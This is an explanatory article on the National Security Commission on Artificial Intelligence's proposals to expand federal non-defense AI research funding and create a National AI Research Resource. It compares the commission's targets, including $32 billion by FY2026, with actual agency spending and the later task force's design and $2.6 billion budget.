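# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence on federal AI research funding and the National AI Research Resource

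## The commission and its first proposals, 2018 to 2020

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body that advised the United States government on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2019 to 2021. It recommended that Congress double federal spending on non-military AI research each year, and by its final report in March 2021 it had set a target of $32 billion for 2026. It also proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared service that would give academic researchers and students computing power and data that few universities can afford. The commission first made both proposals in March 2020, in an early set of recommendations sent to Congress in time for that year's budget debates.

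Congress created the commission in 2018 through section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets defense policy. In the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners describe their task as making recommendations to the President and Congress on developing AI for the country's security and defense needs. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Several members came from companies that sell cloud computing: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google.

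The commission could only advise. Schmidt told reporters on a call covered by Federal News Network that "we don't have the force of law," but he expected lawmakers to follow the recommendations or come close. To make this more likely, the commission's staff drafted bill text that Congress could insert into legislation.

Such text provides funding only if Congress enacts it as an appropriation. An authorization permits a program and may set a spending level for it, but provides no funds, so Congress can authorize $10 million for a research center and then appropriate less, or nothing. Appropriations are made for a fiscal year (FY), which begins on October 1 of the preceding calendar year.

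### The case for more money

Non-defense AI R&D is AI research and development funded by civilian agencies, chiefly the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE). Nobody had a reliable count of it before 2019. That year NITRD, the federal program that coordinates research in networking and information technology, made AI a separate budget category and asked agencies to also report AI work filed under other categories. The requests for FY2020 came to $973 million, of which $654 million was for direct AI research and $319 million was for AI-related work in the other categories. The commission later proposed to double this "about $1 billion", which was the amount agencies had requested rather than spent.

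NSCAI's *Interim Report* (November 2019) argued that the country might lose its lead in AI sooner than people appreciated, and that its military and intelligence agencies would then have to use inferior systems or buy better ones from China or elsewhere. Companies did far more of the research than they had during the Cold War, but the commissioners doubted that they would pay for enough basic science or for research on problems specific to national security, such as learning from scarce data and withstanding deliberate attack. The commissioners wanted federal investment to be several times the existing level but did not yet name a figure.

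Part of this argument rested on "aggressive investments by competitors", for which the evidence was thin. The commissioners conceded in a note that gaps in the data made China's public spending on AI research hard to assess. Some reports had put it in the tens of billions of dollars, while other analyses had put it at a few billion in 2018.

The commission's domestic figures were firmer, though not equally so. It wrote that federal R&D funding for computer science had grown by 12.7 percent over five years, "barely sustaining" a field in which tenure-track positions grew by 118 percent. The second figure came from *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, by Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, and the commission did not make clear what it measured. Wills counted the positions that 409 institutions advertised in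 one hiring season, and cautioned that searches may not lead to hires. The yearly number of advertised positions had therefore grown by 118 percent. The number of professors competing for grants must have grown much more slowly, since most of them already had their jobs. Funding probably lagged behind the field, but the two percentages do not measure by how much.

A better measure is how much good research NSF declined to fund. NSF manages 85 percent of federal funding for academic computer science. In June 2019, it gave the commission figures for core AI research, meaning work on AI methods themselves.

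| Year | Core AI research funded | Highly rated proposals left unfunded | Share of the money sought that NSF could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $122 million | $174 million | 41 percent |
| 2018 | $165 million | $185 million | 47 percent |

"Highly rated" here covers proposals that peer reviewers had judged "competitive" or "highly competitive". The commissioners concluded from these numbers that NSF's budget for basic AI research would have to double just to cover the best proposals it received. The arithmetic holds, with $350 million of good proposals in 2018 against $165 million of funding. However, the figures came from the agency that stood to gain most from an increase, and they describe a narrow slice of its AI spending. NSF (2021), in slides later released from the commission's files, counted nearly $450 million of AI research in FY2018, including applications, systems and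 infrastructure. The backlog was also growing slowly, with the unfunded amount rising by 6 percent between the two years while funding for core research rose by 35 percent.

The commissioners linked the shortage of grants to professors leaving for industry. They cited a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, which found that 180 AI faculty left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, including 40 in 2018. Scarce grants are one possible cause, and higher industry salaries are another. Whatever the cause, the departures worried the commissioners because universities with fewer professors train fewer researchers, and more of the remaining research follows commercial interests.

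### The request for fiscal year 2021

In its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), NSCAI asked Congress to "immediately double" non-defense AI R&D to $2 billion for FY2021, as the first of several increases. Work told reporters that spending should double again in FY2022. The commission started with civilian research partly because it had not finished studying the Pentagon's research budget. Defense News reported that Work also described civilian research as "where we felt we were falling further behind."

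The commission divided the increase as follows.

| Recipient | Increase | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | $450 million | $300 million for core AI grants, $100 million for a network of AI research institutes, $50 million for semiconductors and microelectronics |
| DOE | $300 million | $150 million for its Office of Science, $100 million for the nuclear security laboratories, $50 million for two smaller offices |
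| NIH | $125 million | AI in biomedicine and neuroscience, including work on pandemics |
| Fellowships | $100 million | Students and faculty, through existing programs at four agencies |
| NASA | $75 million | Autonomous operations in space |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $50 million | Testing standards and ways to measure what AI systems can do |

These lines add up to $1.1 billion, more than the "approximately $1 billion" in the text. The difference is mostly defense spending, on the nuclear security laboratories and $21 million of the fellowships, which the commission wanted to fund from within existing defense totals. Without it, the civilian increase is about $980 million, nearly equal to the $973 million base. The $300 million for core grants at NSF would have more than covered the 2018 backlog of $185 million.

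The commission wanted the new research money, defense and non-defense, to go first to six areas:

- machine learning that needs few or no labeled examples, or that carries over what it learned on one task to another;
- methods for testing and validating AI systems;
- machine learning that holds up under adverse conditions;
- situations in which many AI systems, or AI systems and people, interact;
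- AI for simulation, modeling and engineering design;
- scene understanding, which means combining several kinds of sensor data to interpret a complex environment.

It presented these as near-term priorities that mattered for security, and not as a complete research agenda.

The Trump administration had already proposed, in February 2020, to double non-defense AI research by 2022, and the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2019) had called for $25 billion a year in federal AI R&D by FY2025. Besides its speed, the commission's request differed from the administration's in requiring that the money raise each agency's total budget rather than come from its other programs. Agencies also had to spend it on new research, "not to support re-labeled existing efforts".

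The President's budget explains why the commission insisted on this. The commission calculated that the budget would have cut federal R&D by 9 percent overall, with cuts of 6 percent at NSF, 7 percent at NIH, 17 percent at DOE's Office of Science and 19 percent at NIST. Yet NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* budget chapter for the same year showed AI funding rising from $465 million in FY2019 to $868 million. An agency can increase AI funding while its total budget falls only by taking money from other fields or by counting more of its existing work as AI. The commission objected that paying for AI out of other fields' budgets would be partly self-defeating, because AI draws on advances in fields such as mathematics and much of its value lies in its use across the sciences.

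Compliance with the condition was also hard to check. The official breakdown of AI spending by agency for FY2020 and FY2021 was not due until the summer of 2020, and the commission complained that this was too late to inform Congress's appropriations decisions.

### The first plan for a shared research resource

The second problem the commission described was a divide between "haves" in the private sector and "have nots" in academia, which grants alone would not have fixed. Much AI research needed large amounts of computing power, mostly from specialized chips, and large, well-prepared data sets, and companies held most of both. The commission estimated that the computing for a leading-edge model cost from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Only a few elite universities could afford that, so researchers elsewhere chose projects that fit the data they already had, and their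 students did not learn to work at the larger scale.

The commission proposed the NAIRR, which would give researchers and students compute, government data sets prepared for machine learning and stored alongside the compute, teaching tools, and support staff. It asked for $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot, to be supplemented by contributions from companies. It preferred partnerships with existing providers to a government data center, which would have been expensive to set up.

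First, though, a task force under NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would have 180 days to write a roadmap. The commission left four matters to it:

- **Ownership:** which agency or organization would build, run and staff the resource.
- **Governance:** who would set its direction, choose the data sets and decide which researchers got how much.
- **Capabilities:** what the system had to do, such as controlling access and letting researchers compute on sensitive data that never leaves the platform.
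- **Sustainment:** how public and private money together would keep it running at minimal cost to the researcher.

The core of this plan was not the commission's own idea. On March 28, 2020, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), called for a "National Research Cloud" in a Stanford HAI post now titled *National AI Research Resource* (2020). Like the commission, they wanted affordable compute, secure access to government data and expert help for academics, and asked for a task force from government, academia and industry. They gave a more expensive example than the commission's, noting that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train a single chatbot, Meena. At that price, the commission's $25 million would have paid for about 16 such training runs, leaving nothing for staff or data. Etchemendy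 emphasized the geographic side of the problem in Axios's *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), saying that a researcher at a college in Kansas, for example, had no means of doing such work.

The commission acknowledged the overlap, citing the Stanford call in a footnote as "a similar proposal". Stanford's effort began some months before the post. In 2019, HAI started gathering the leaders of 22 universities behind a joint letter to the President and Congress, but it held the letter back when the pandemic struck. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) credits Li and Etchemendy with proposing the cloud first. Stanford HAI's later *Building a National AI Research Resource* more modestly describes them as "among the first" to do so, in late 2019.

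That wording is probably right, because parts of the idea were already in circulation. A presidential order of February 2019 had directed agencies to open up data, models and computing to AI researchers. In November 2019, the commissioners had suggested public-private partnerships for cloud computing and the expansion of CloudBank, an NSF pilot that connected its grantees with commercial clouds. In March 2020, the commission added a price, a pilot and a draft law.

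### From the commission's draft to section 5106

The commission's draft law covered only the NAIRR. The commission supplied a funding table but no bill text for its request to double research funding, because that request depended on annual appropriations.

Congress took up the NAIRR quickly. On June 4, 2020, Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*, and Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced a companion bill the same day. Mozilla backed the legislation, as did Google and Amazon's cloud division, which both had executives on the commission and were possible suppliers. The bill already differed from the commission's draft. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) summarized it as creating a twelve-member task force to investigate whether such a resource was feasible.

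That version became law on January 1, 2021, in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the defense authorization act for FY2021. Section 5106, codified in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) chapter, created the task force. The Computing Community Consortium, which had brought together more than 100 researchers in 2018 and 2019 to write a roadmap for AI research, reports that it also gave lawmakers significant input.

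| | Commission's draft, March 2020 | Section 5106 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Produce a roadmap and the parameters of a pilot | Investigate "feasibility and advisability", and propose a roadmap |
| Members | No fixed number, from agencies, academia and companies | 12: four federal, four from higher education, four from private organizations |
| Time allowed | 180 days | 12 months from the appointments to an interim report, then 6 months to a final one |
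| Next step | A five-year pilot under the agency that the task force picks | None: the task force reports to Congress and the President, then disbands |
| Money | "Sufficient" funding for the pilot, with $25 million requested separately | No sum |

Congress kept much of the commission's language, including the list of required capabilities. The definition of the resource is nearly word for word the same, except that Congress dropped the phrase "cloud-based", which left room for other kinds of machines. Congress also added an assessment of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, where the commission's draft had little beyond techniques for anonymizing data.

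The larger change was to the task force's purpose. The commission had treated the need for a NAIRR as settled and wanted a panel to work out the details before a pilot began. Congress asked the task force whether the country should have one at all, and made no commitment to act on the answer. Studying the question first was sensible for a program with no design and no known cost, but it meant that a pilot would need a new decision and funding after the task force had finished.

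The Act's research funding goals were closer to the President's budget than to the commission's request. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, put them at just over $1 billion for FY2021 across three civilian agencies, including the $868 million that NSF had requested for itself. That year's appropriations law allowed NSF to spend up to $868 million on AI. This ceiling let NSF shift money toward AI but did not require the increase in its total budget that the commission had requested.

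## The $32 billion target and what was spent, 2021 to 2026

NSCAI delivered its final report on March 1, 2021, two months after the National AI Initiative Act became law. The Act's funding goals started at just over $1 billion and rose modestly over five years, while the commission asked for $32 billion a year by FY2026.

The commission argues for the increase in Chapter 11 of its report and lists the steps for Congress in a companion "blueprint", NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*. Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on Chapter 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

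### The plan

The commissioners gave much the same reasons as in 2020, but the scale of funding and the agency that would spend part of it were new.

The commissioners proposed an independent National Technology Foundation, with a budget of $1 billion in FY2022 and $20 billion in FY2026. NSF's whole budget at the time was $8.5 billion. The commissioners saw a gap between NSF and DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. NSF mostly funds basic science, and DARPA develops technology for national security. The new foundation would turn science into working technology for the wider economy. It would fund companies as well as universities, run prize competitions and test facilities, and include a unit modeled on DARPA, whose program managers have wide freedom to choose projects. Its eight fields would be AI, biotechnology, quantum computing, semiconductors, robotics, advanced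 networking, advanced manufacturing and energy. The commissioners wanted Congress to pay for it without taking money from NSF or DARPA.

The commission also asked for 30 more National AI Research Institutes. Each institute is a group of universities and partners that receives about $4 million a year for five years to work on one theme, such as trustworthy AI or AI in agriculture. Seven had opened in 2020 and NSF planned eight more for 2021, so 30 more would have tripled the total to 45. They would have cost $600 million, spread over three years of appropriations. This request had better evidence behind it than most of the plan, because in the first round NSF had lacked the money for more than 30 proposals it judged worthy of support. Congress did not provide the $600 million. NITRD counted $118.5 million for all the institutes in FY2023 and $69 million in FY2024.

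Smaller items included $30 million a year for the NAIRR and awards for up to 100 leading researchers. Each researcher would receive about $5.5 million over five years and would have to stay at an American university or research institute.

Finally, the commissioners wanted total federal R&D spending to reach at least 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). SCSP (2024), a think tank that Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work, notes that federal R&D has declined steadily as a share of GDP for six decades. The commissioners thought that increasing the spending by about $15 billion a year for five years could reverse this decline. But under their own AI plan, civilian AI research alone would grow by $16 billion in FY2026. Unless Congress increased total R&D spending by more than $15 billion that year, it would have had to cut funding for other fields, which the commission had objected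 to in 2020.

The front of the report gives a different total. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called "the $40 billion we recommend" for federal AI R&D "a modest down payment", without saying what it covered or over what period. It is almost certainly the $32 billion plus the $8 billion a year that the commission sought for AI research at the Defense Department, which was then spending about $1.5 billion, according to Peterson. On that reading, $40 billion is the yearly rate at the end of the plan, and the whole plan would have cost much more.

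### Five doublings in six years

The blueprint calls for Congress to double spending annually "from the baseline of $1 billion in Fiscal Year 2020" and to reach $32 billion by FY2026. These targets don't match, because doubling every year from FY2020 would bring spending to $32 billion in FY2025, a year early.

NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix, gives the intended schedule, which starts with $2 billion in FY2022. Starting in FY2021 was impractical because that year was already five months old and Congress had passed its appropriations. The five years total $62 billion, more than half of it in the last year.

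The commissioners did not derive the $32 billion from a list of projects and their costs. According to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*, the draft report said the increases would bring AI funding close to federal spending on biomedical research. That comparison conveys the ambition but does not explain why AI research would need as much money as biomedical research.

### What the agencies spent

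NITRD's official figures are the best available record. The most recent are in its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May. The last column below excludes the Defense Department, including DARPA, wherever NITRD's breakdown allows.

| Fiscal year | NSCAI target | NITRD total | Status of the figure | Total without the Defense Department |
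|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 billion (baseline) | $1.1 billion | Enacted | $1.1 billion |
| 2021 | None | $1.5 billion | Requested | $1.5 billion |
| 2022 | $2 billion | $2.9 billion | Actual | No breakdown |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.2 billion | Actual | $2.5 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.9 billion | Actual | $3.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $4.2 billion | Estimated from enacted appropriations | $3.3 billion |
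| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.8 billion | Requested | $2.2 billion |

The government probably met the first target. If defense agencies made up about the same share of the NITRD total in FY2022 as in FY2023, civilian spending was around $2.3 billion. After that, the target doubled every year, while spending grew by about a tenth to a quarter a year. By FY2025, civilian agencies had about a fifth of what the commission had recommended for that year.

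In 2020, a White House advisory council called for a smaller target of $10 billion a year by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding*. Civilian spending was on pace for that target in FY2025. It stood at $3.3 billion, the level it would reach that year if it grew at a constant annual rate from $1.1 billion in FY2020 to $10 billion in FY2030.

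Some of the growth came from changes in what NITRD counted. The early figures covered only civilian agencies. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* describes the $1.5 billion for FY2021 as a "nondefense" request. The FY2023 supplement added Defense Department figures, according to GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022), but NITRD continued to call the series "nondefense".

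This has caused confusion about FY2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, wrote in *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* that the government "invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defense AI R&D" that year. That number matches the $3,316 million in NITRD (2024), but the NITRD figure was the President's request and included $314 million for DARPA and $362 million for other defense offices. The civilian request was $2.6 billion. By coincidence, the later estimate of civilian spending is also $3.3 billion, so the CSIS figure is about right.

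NITRD's totals still combine "core" spending, on direct AI research, with "crosscut" spending, the AI portion of work filed under other headings such as robotics or data management. In FY2024 the core came to $2.2 billion and the crosscut to $1.7 billion, of which NIH reported $980 million.

Agencies have to judge how much of a mixed program is AI, and NIH's FY2024 figures show how a change in that judgment can look like new money. NITRD published the figures twice, in November 2024 based on enacted appropriations and in May 2026 as actual spending. Between the two reports, NIH's budget for data management barely changed, from $1,311 million to $1,328 million, but the part NIH counted as AI rose by a third, from $400 million to $535 million.

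NIH seems to count a standard share of its data management budget as AI instead of adding up projects year by year, and to have raised that share between the reports. In the first report, it counted 30.5 percent in each of the three years covered, including the year for which it was still requesting money, and in the second it counted 40.3 percent in each year. The higher share may be more accurate, since AI methods have spread through biomedical research, but it added about $130 million to the AI total for FY2024 with almost no increase in the underlying budget.

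The FY2024 total across all agencies rose by about $900 million between the two reports, and slightly more than half of the rise was in the crosscut. NITRD explains that actual spending tends to exceed requests in high-priority fields because agencies receive and fund more proposals than they planned for. That is plausible for NSF, whose total computing research budget for the year also came out higher, but it explains little of the change at NIH.

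The commission's baseline had the same weakness. *Total AI-Related R&D Funding Between NIH and NSF Grew* (Dascoli, 2021) reported an estimate of $1.6 billion for NIH and NSF alone in 2019, well above the official count for all civilian agencies a year later. Doubling that figure five times would have given $51 billion.

The label on the data has also changed recently, with some federal pages, including NITRD's page on the working group for this research, now using "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of AI.

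### Congress and the President's budgets

Few people who followed appropriations expected Congress to adopt the plan. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) added up all the report's requests to more than $170 billion over several years and called them "aspirational" because of the limits on federal budgets. That total is somewhat too high because it counts the technology foundation and the AI increases separately, though the foundation would have spent part of the AI money. The prediction that Congress would not adopt the plan was still correct. When two House subcommittees questioned the commission's leaders on March 12, 2021, nobody asked directly about the overall funding.

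Congress was more interested in the foundation. Senator Chuck Schumer, who became majority leader in 2021, had first discussed a similar idea at a conference the commission hosted in 2019. His Endless Frontier Act proposed spending $100 billion on priority technologies over five years through an enlarged and renamed NSF. Parts of it became law in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which is best known for its subsidies to semiconductor factories.

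The Act gave NSF's new directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships a permanent legal basis. The directorate funds practical research and helps bring the results to market, which was much of the purpose of the separate foundation the commission had proposed. But because it is part of NSF, it competes with basic science for the same agency's appropriation, which the commissioners had wanted to avoid. The Act authorized about $20 billion for the directorate over five years, less than the $51 billion the commission had sought for the foundation.

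Those sums were only authorizations, and the Atlantic Council found that appropriations for NSF, DOE and NIST fell well short of the levels in the Act. In September 2024, SCSP (2024) also called the Act underfunded and said AI spending was far below the $32 billion target.

In May 2024, a bipartisan working group of four senators, led by Schumer, urged Congress to reach the commission's target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI "as soon as possible". This was the most prominent endorsement of the target, but it came in a policy roadmap rather than a bill and set no yearly schedule. Civilian agencies' AI funding rose by only about 7 percent in the next fiscal year.

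The administration that took office in 2025 requested $2.2 billion for AI research at civilian agencies in FY2026, the year of the $32 billion target. This was about a third less than the estimate for FY2025. The request would have cut NSF's AI funding by 42 percent and NIH's by 41 percent.

NITRD attributes the drop partly to efficiency savings and partly to the usual gap between requests and actual spending. That gap explains some of the drop, since the civilian cut is smaller, at 17 percent, when compared with the previous year's request.

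AI would still have fared better under the request than the fields around it. NSF's spending on all computing and networking research would have fallen by 57 percent. AI's share of that spending would have grown while the mathematics, hardware and software research it draws on lost funding, as the commission had feared in 2020. Congress rejected most of the cut proposed for NSF as a whole, so AI spending in FY2026 was probably well above the request, but it cannot have been close to $32 billion.

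### Could researchers have used the money?

The commission's own evidence supports the early increases much better than the later ones. The first would have added $1 billion, and the last $16 billion in a single year. In 2019, NSF funded $188 million of core AI research and turned away another $178 million of highly rated proposals. It also could not afford about 30 worthy institutes, which would have cost another $120 million a year. In total, about $300 million a year of good work went unfunded. Other agencies must have had backlogs too, and more money would have attracted more proposals, so universities could plausibly have used the first increase.

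In its funding table, the commission wrote that budgets for semiconductor research should rise "as absorptive capacity increases", meaning as the field becomes able to use more money. It set no such condition for AI, although it described AI talent as scarce.

The commission's historical model was the response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. Congress more than tripled NSF's budget in one year, from $40 million to $134 million, and had raised it to nearly $500 million by 1968. This shows that an agency can take in a lot of money quickly, but the AI plan called for a sixteenfold increase over four years, much faster than NSF's twelvefold increase over ten.

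The $32 billion would have been easier to spend because it was not all for university grants. Fellowships would have trained more researchers, though a doctorate takes about as long as the whole plan. Companies could have applied to the technology foundation, and computing for AI can use up almost any budget. But these uses also change the plan's purpose, because most of the later money would have gone to equipment and commercial development, which the shortage of academic grants could not justify.

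### Public and private research

A second objection is that companies already spend so much on AI that public money adds little. CSIS puts private investment in AI in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, over thirty times what civilian agencies spent on AI research. The comparison exaggerates the gap because private investment also pays for expenses such as data centers and sales staff. The commission made a similar mistake when it cited an estimate that five technology companies had spent $80.5 billion "on AI R&D alone in 2018", which is roughly what they reported for all R&D. Private spending on AI research is still clearly many times larger than public spending.

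CSIS replies that public and private research funding are "complements, not substitutes". Companies pay for research when they expect to capture enough of the benefit. Much of the benefit of early research goes to others, so even rich companies do less of it than would be best for society. Public money can pay for the early work, and companies can then build on the results. CSIS points out that federal agencies funded early AI programs in the 1950s and 1960s and much of the later work on neural networks and machine learning. The Trump administration also accepts the principle. NITRD's 2026 supplement describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments".

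This is a good argument for having a public research budget, but Congress can't use it to decide how large the budget should be. The history comes from a time when companies had less reason to invest in AI. They now fund some of the research that CSIS cites as neglected, such as cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), because they need it for their own products. The case for public funding is strongest where a company would gain little from the answer or would prefer to keep it private. CSIS concedes that the original target "may no longer be feasible" while federal research budgets are shrinking.

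Private spending can also widen the gap in computing power that led the commission to propose the NAIRR. The Atlantic Council says the most important thing academic AI researchers lack is access to advanced computing. A larger grant budget would help only if researchers could buy enough compute with it, and buying compute one grant at a time is an expensive way to get it.

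## The task force's design for the resource, 2021 to 2023

In its final report, NSCAI still proposed the NAIRR as the remedy for the shortage of computing. It asked Congress to start with $30 million a year, about a thousandth of the $32 billion it wanted for AI research in FY2026. The money would pay for staff and cloud computing, companies would also contribute, and the budget would grow with the number of users. Only verified researchers and students could use the service. As in 2020, the commission did not want a government-run data center.

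The commissioners also proposed testbeds and data programs to accompany the NAIRR. Federal agencies would build testbeds, such as a test range for self-driving vehicles, where researchers could try out AI systems in realistic conditions. DOE would spend $25 million a year preparing complex scientific data sets for AI training. NSF would spend another $25 million a year on an open knowledge network, a public store of linked facts about the world. The commissioners believed that only the biggest technology companies could then afford to build one. Together, the two data programs would have cost more than the NAIRR.

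### The task force

The task force that Congress had ordered in the National AI Initiative Act began work in June 2021. NSF and OSTP each supplied a co-chair. One of the 12 members was Fei-Fei Li, who had co-written Stanford's call for a national research cloud. Another was Andrew Moore of Google's cloud division, who as a commissioner had abstained on the chapter that contained the NAIRR proposal. Public computing centers also had a stake in the outcome, and member Dan Stanzione ran one likely supplier, the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

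The NAIRR Task Force released its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (January 2023), after holding 11 public meetings and consulting 65 outside experts. It also requested written comments twice. The first request, in July 2021, drew 84 responses, including some from Amazon's cloud division, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and the second drew 24. The wider public showed less interest. Eight people spoke at a listening session in June 2022, which was scheduled for two hours but ended after 55 minutes.

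The NAIRR Task Force proposed a single management body under a board of governors in its interim report of May 2022, but had not decided whether to include confidential data. Stanford HAI (2022) said this version "aligned very closely" with its own plan. By the final report, the task force had replaced the board with a committee of agency officials and decided to include confidential data.

The task force concluded that a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and focused mostly on how to build it. The commission's reasons for wanting one were mainly about security and competition, while the task force put more weight on who gets to do AI research. It pointed out that Hispanic students earned about 7 percent of the AI doctorates awarded to US residents in 2020, and Black students 2 percent. Limited access to computing is at most one cause of those gaps.

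### How the NAIRR would work

The task force set four goals for the NAIRR: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. It proposed a federation of computers, data sets and software owned by many organizations, with one website through which researchers could reach all of it.

| Body | Who | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee | Senior officials from agencies with a stake in AI research | Sets the strategy and chooses the operating entity and the resource providers |
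| Administrative home | NSF | Funds and oversees the operating entity, through an office of 8 to 10 federal staff |
| Operating entity | An independent organization outside government | Runs the portal, user support and security, and reviews requests for computing |
| Resource providers | Universities, national laboratories and companies | Supply the computing, data and training |

The task force modeled this arrangement on the government's large X-ray and neutron facilities, where one agency manages the core and others help pay for the experimental stations around it. Members feared that a single agency in full control would neglect researchers whose work fell outside its mission. A majority chose NSF as the administrative home.

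Sharing control also made the funding less secure. Congress would have to fund NSF for the operating entity and several other agencies separately for the resources. If some of those agencies got no money for this, the portal would give researchers access to few resources.

The task force's design opened the NAIRR to researchers, teachers and students at US universities and colleges, staff of nonprofit organizations and government agencies, and small companies that already held federal research grants. Stanford HAI had advised starting with university faculty and their students, because the country has over 31 million small businesses and officials would struggle to decide which of them did research. The task force avoided most of that problem by admitting only companies with grants.

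The members measured capacity in hours on machines with four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The NAIRR would open with 48 to 60 million of these hours a year, enough to give 50,000 people about 1,000 hours each. Alternatively, it could serve 25,000 people and let 40 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Capacity would later triple. The members also wanted at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

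### From application to use

Suppose a professor at a state university and three graduate students want to train a model to map flood damage from satellite images. They would register on the portal and take a course on privacy and civil rights, which every user would repeat each year. They would then file a startup request for about $1,000 worth of computing, using a simple form. Staff at the operating entity would answer within two weeks. The team could use this allocation to test its code and work out how much computing the full project needed.

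A team could get the rest in two ways. If a participating agency was already paying for the project, it could add computing credits to the team's grant. Otherwise, the team would send the operating entity a proposal estimating the hours it needed. A panel of reviewers would meet every quarter and could approve, cut or reject the request, or direct the team to a different machine. Because AI workloads are hard to predict, a team that ran out could ask for a supplement or buy more time.

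The students would then choose a data set and a computer from the portal's catalog and start the job. Moving many terabytes over the internet takes hours, so the task force wanted to keep large data sets next to the computers that would process them. The location of the data could therefore determine who supplied the computing. NASA was already storing its new Earth science data in the cloud, so the team might have to rent computing from a company even if a public supercomputer was available.

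Satellite images are open data, and the team would work with them in an open zone. If it also wanted confidential government records on household incomes, it would have to apply for them separately and use a secure zone. The operating entity would follow the "Five Safes" there, a set of checks on the project, the people, the computing environment, the data and any results that leave the system. An ethics board would help write the criteria for judging proposals, and a public register would list each project's aims, methods and data.

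The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organizations that study the social effects of technology, pointed out a limit of such checks in a joint response to the first request for comments. Rules about access do little to control what happens to a model afterwards, when a company could use it in a way the reviewers never considered.

The task force planned the launch in four phases. In the first year, the government would set up the program and choose the operating entity. In the second phase, the operating entity would hire staff, write policies and start on the portal. The third phase would begin when the first researchers got access, no later than 21 months after the start. The fourth phase, full operation, would begin by the fourth year.

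Under the task force's tight schedule, the operating entity might not invite bids from resource providers until six months after its own selection, and it had to open the NAIRR three months after that. The first users would therefore have relied mostly on existing computers and cloud contracts. The task force also suggested a pilot on existing systems to give some researchers access while the government built the rest.

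### The $2.6 billion budget

| Item | Cost over six years | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $2.25 billion | Computing, data, software and training |
| Operating entity | $370 million | The portal, user support, data curation, technical development and governance |
| Evaluation | $30 million | Reviews by an outside body |

These lines total $2.65 billion, which the NAIRR Task Force gave as $2.6 billion. Congress would appropriate the $2.25 billion to several agencies, which would commit $750 million of it to new resource providers every two years. Each provider would serve for up to six years, so the agencies could replace about a third of the resources every two years. The largest possible award would be $200 million, with about $90 million to buy equipment and $110 million to run it. If every award followed that split, only about $1 billion of the $2.25 billion would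 go to equipment.

To estimate the need, the task force started with one agency's spending on advanced computing between FY2016 and FY2021. It calculated that meeting all demand in those years would have cost just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53,000 each. It then allowed for growth in the field and for data, software and training.

The result depends partly on judgment and is hard to reconcile with the capacity the task force planned. At $53,000 per user, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people, but the task force expected the finished NAIRR to have room for 150,000. Faster and cheaper chips could explain some of the difference.

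The total averages about $430 million a year, more than 14 times the $30 million the commission requested. The commission's figure was a starting budget for a small staff and rented computing, and the commissioners expected companies to contribute and Congress to add more as users joined. The task force budgeted for a finished system that every federally funded AI researcher would use to some extent. It also expected the government to pay for nearly all of it, because high fees would exclude the people who most needed the service. The operating entity alone would have cost about $60 million a year, twice the commission's entire request.

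At the task force's cost per user, $30 million a year would have served about 3,400 researchers, even if all of it went to computing. That is enough for a pilot but far too little for a national service. The larger sum was harder to find because it equaled about a sixth of what civilian agencies spent on all AI research in FY2023. Without new money from Congress, the agencies would have had to cut research grants to pay for it.

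### Public machines or commercial clouds

Part of the $2.25 billion would go to companies whose dominance had motivated the proposal. In their 2021 response, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society argued that only the large technology companies could supply enough computing in the short or medium term, and that paying them would strengthen their control of AI infrastructure and make them harder to regulate. Researchers also use the companies' software, which influences the kind of research they do.

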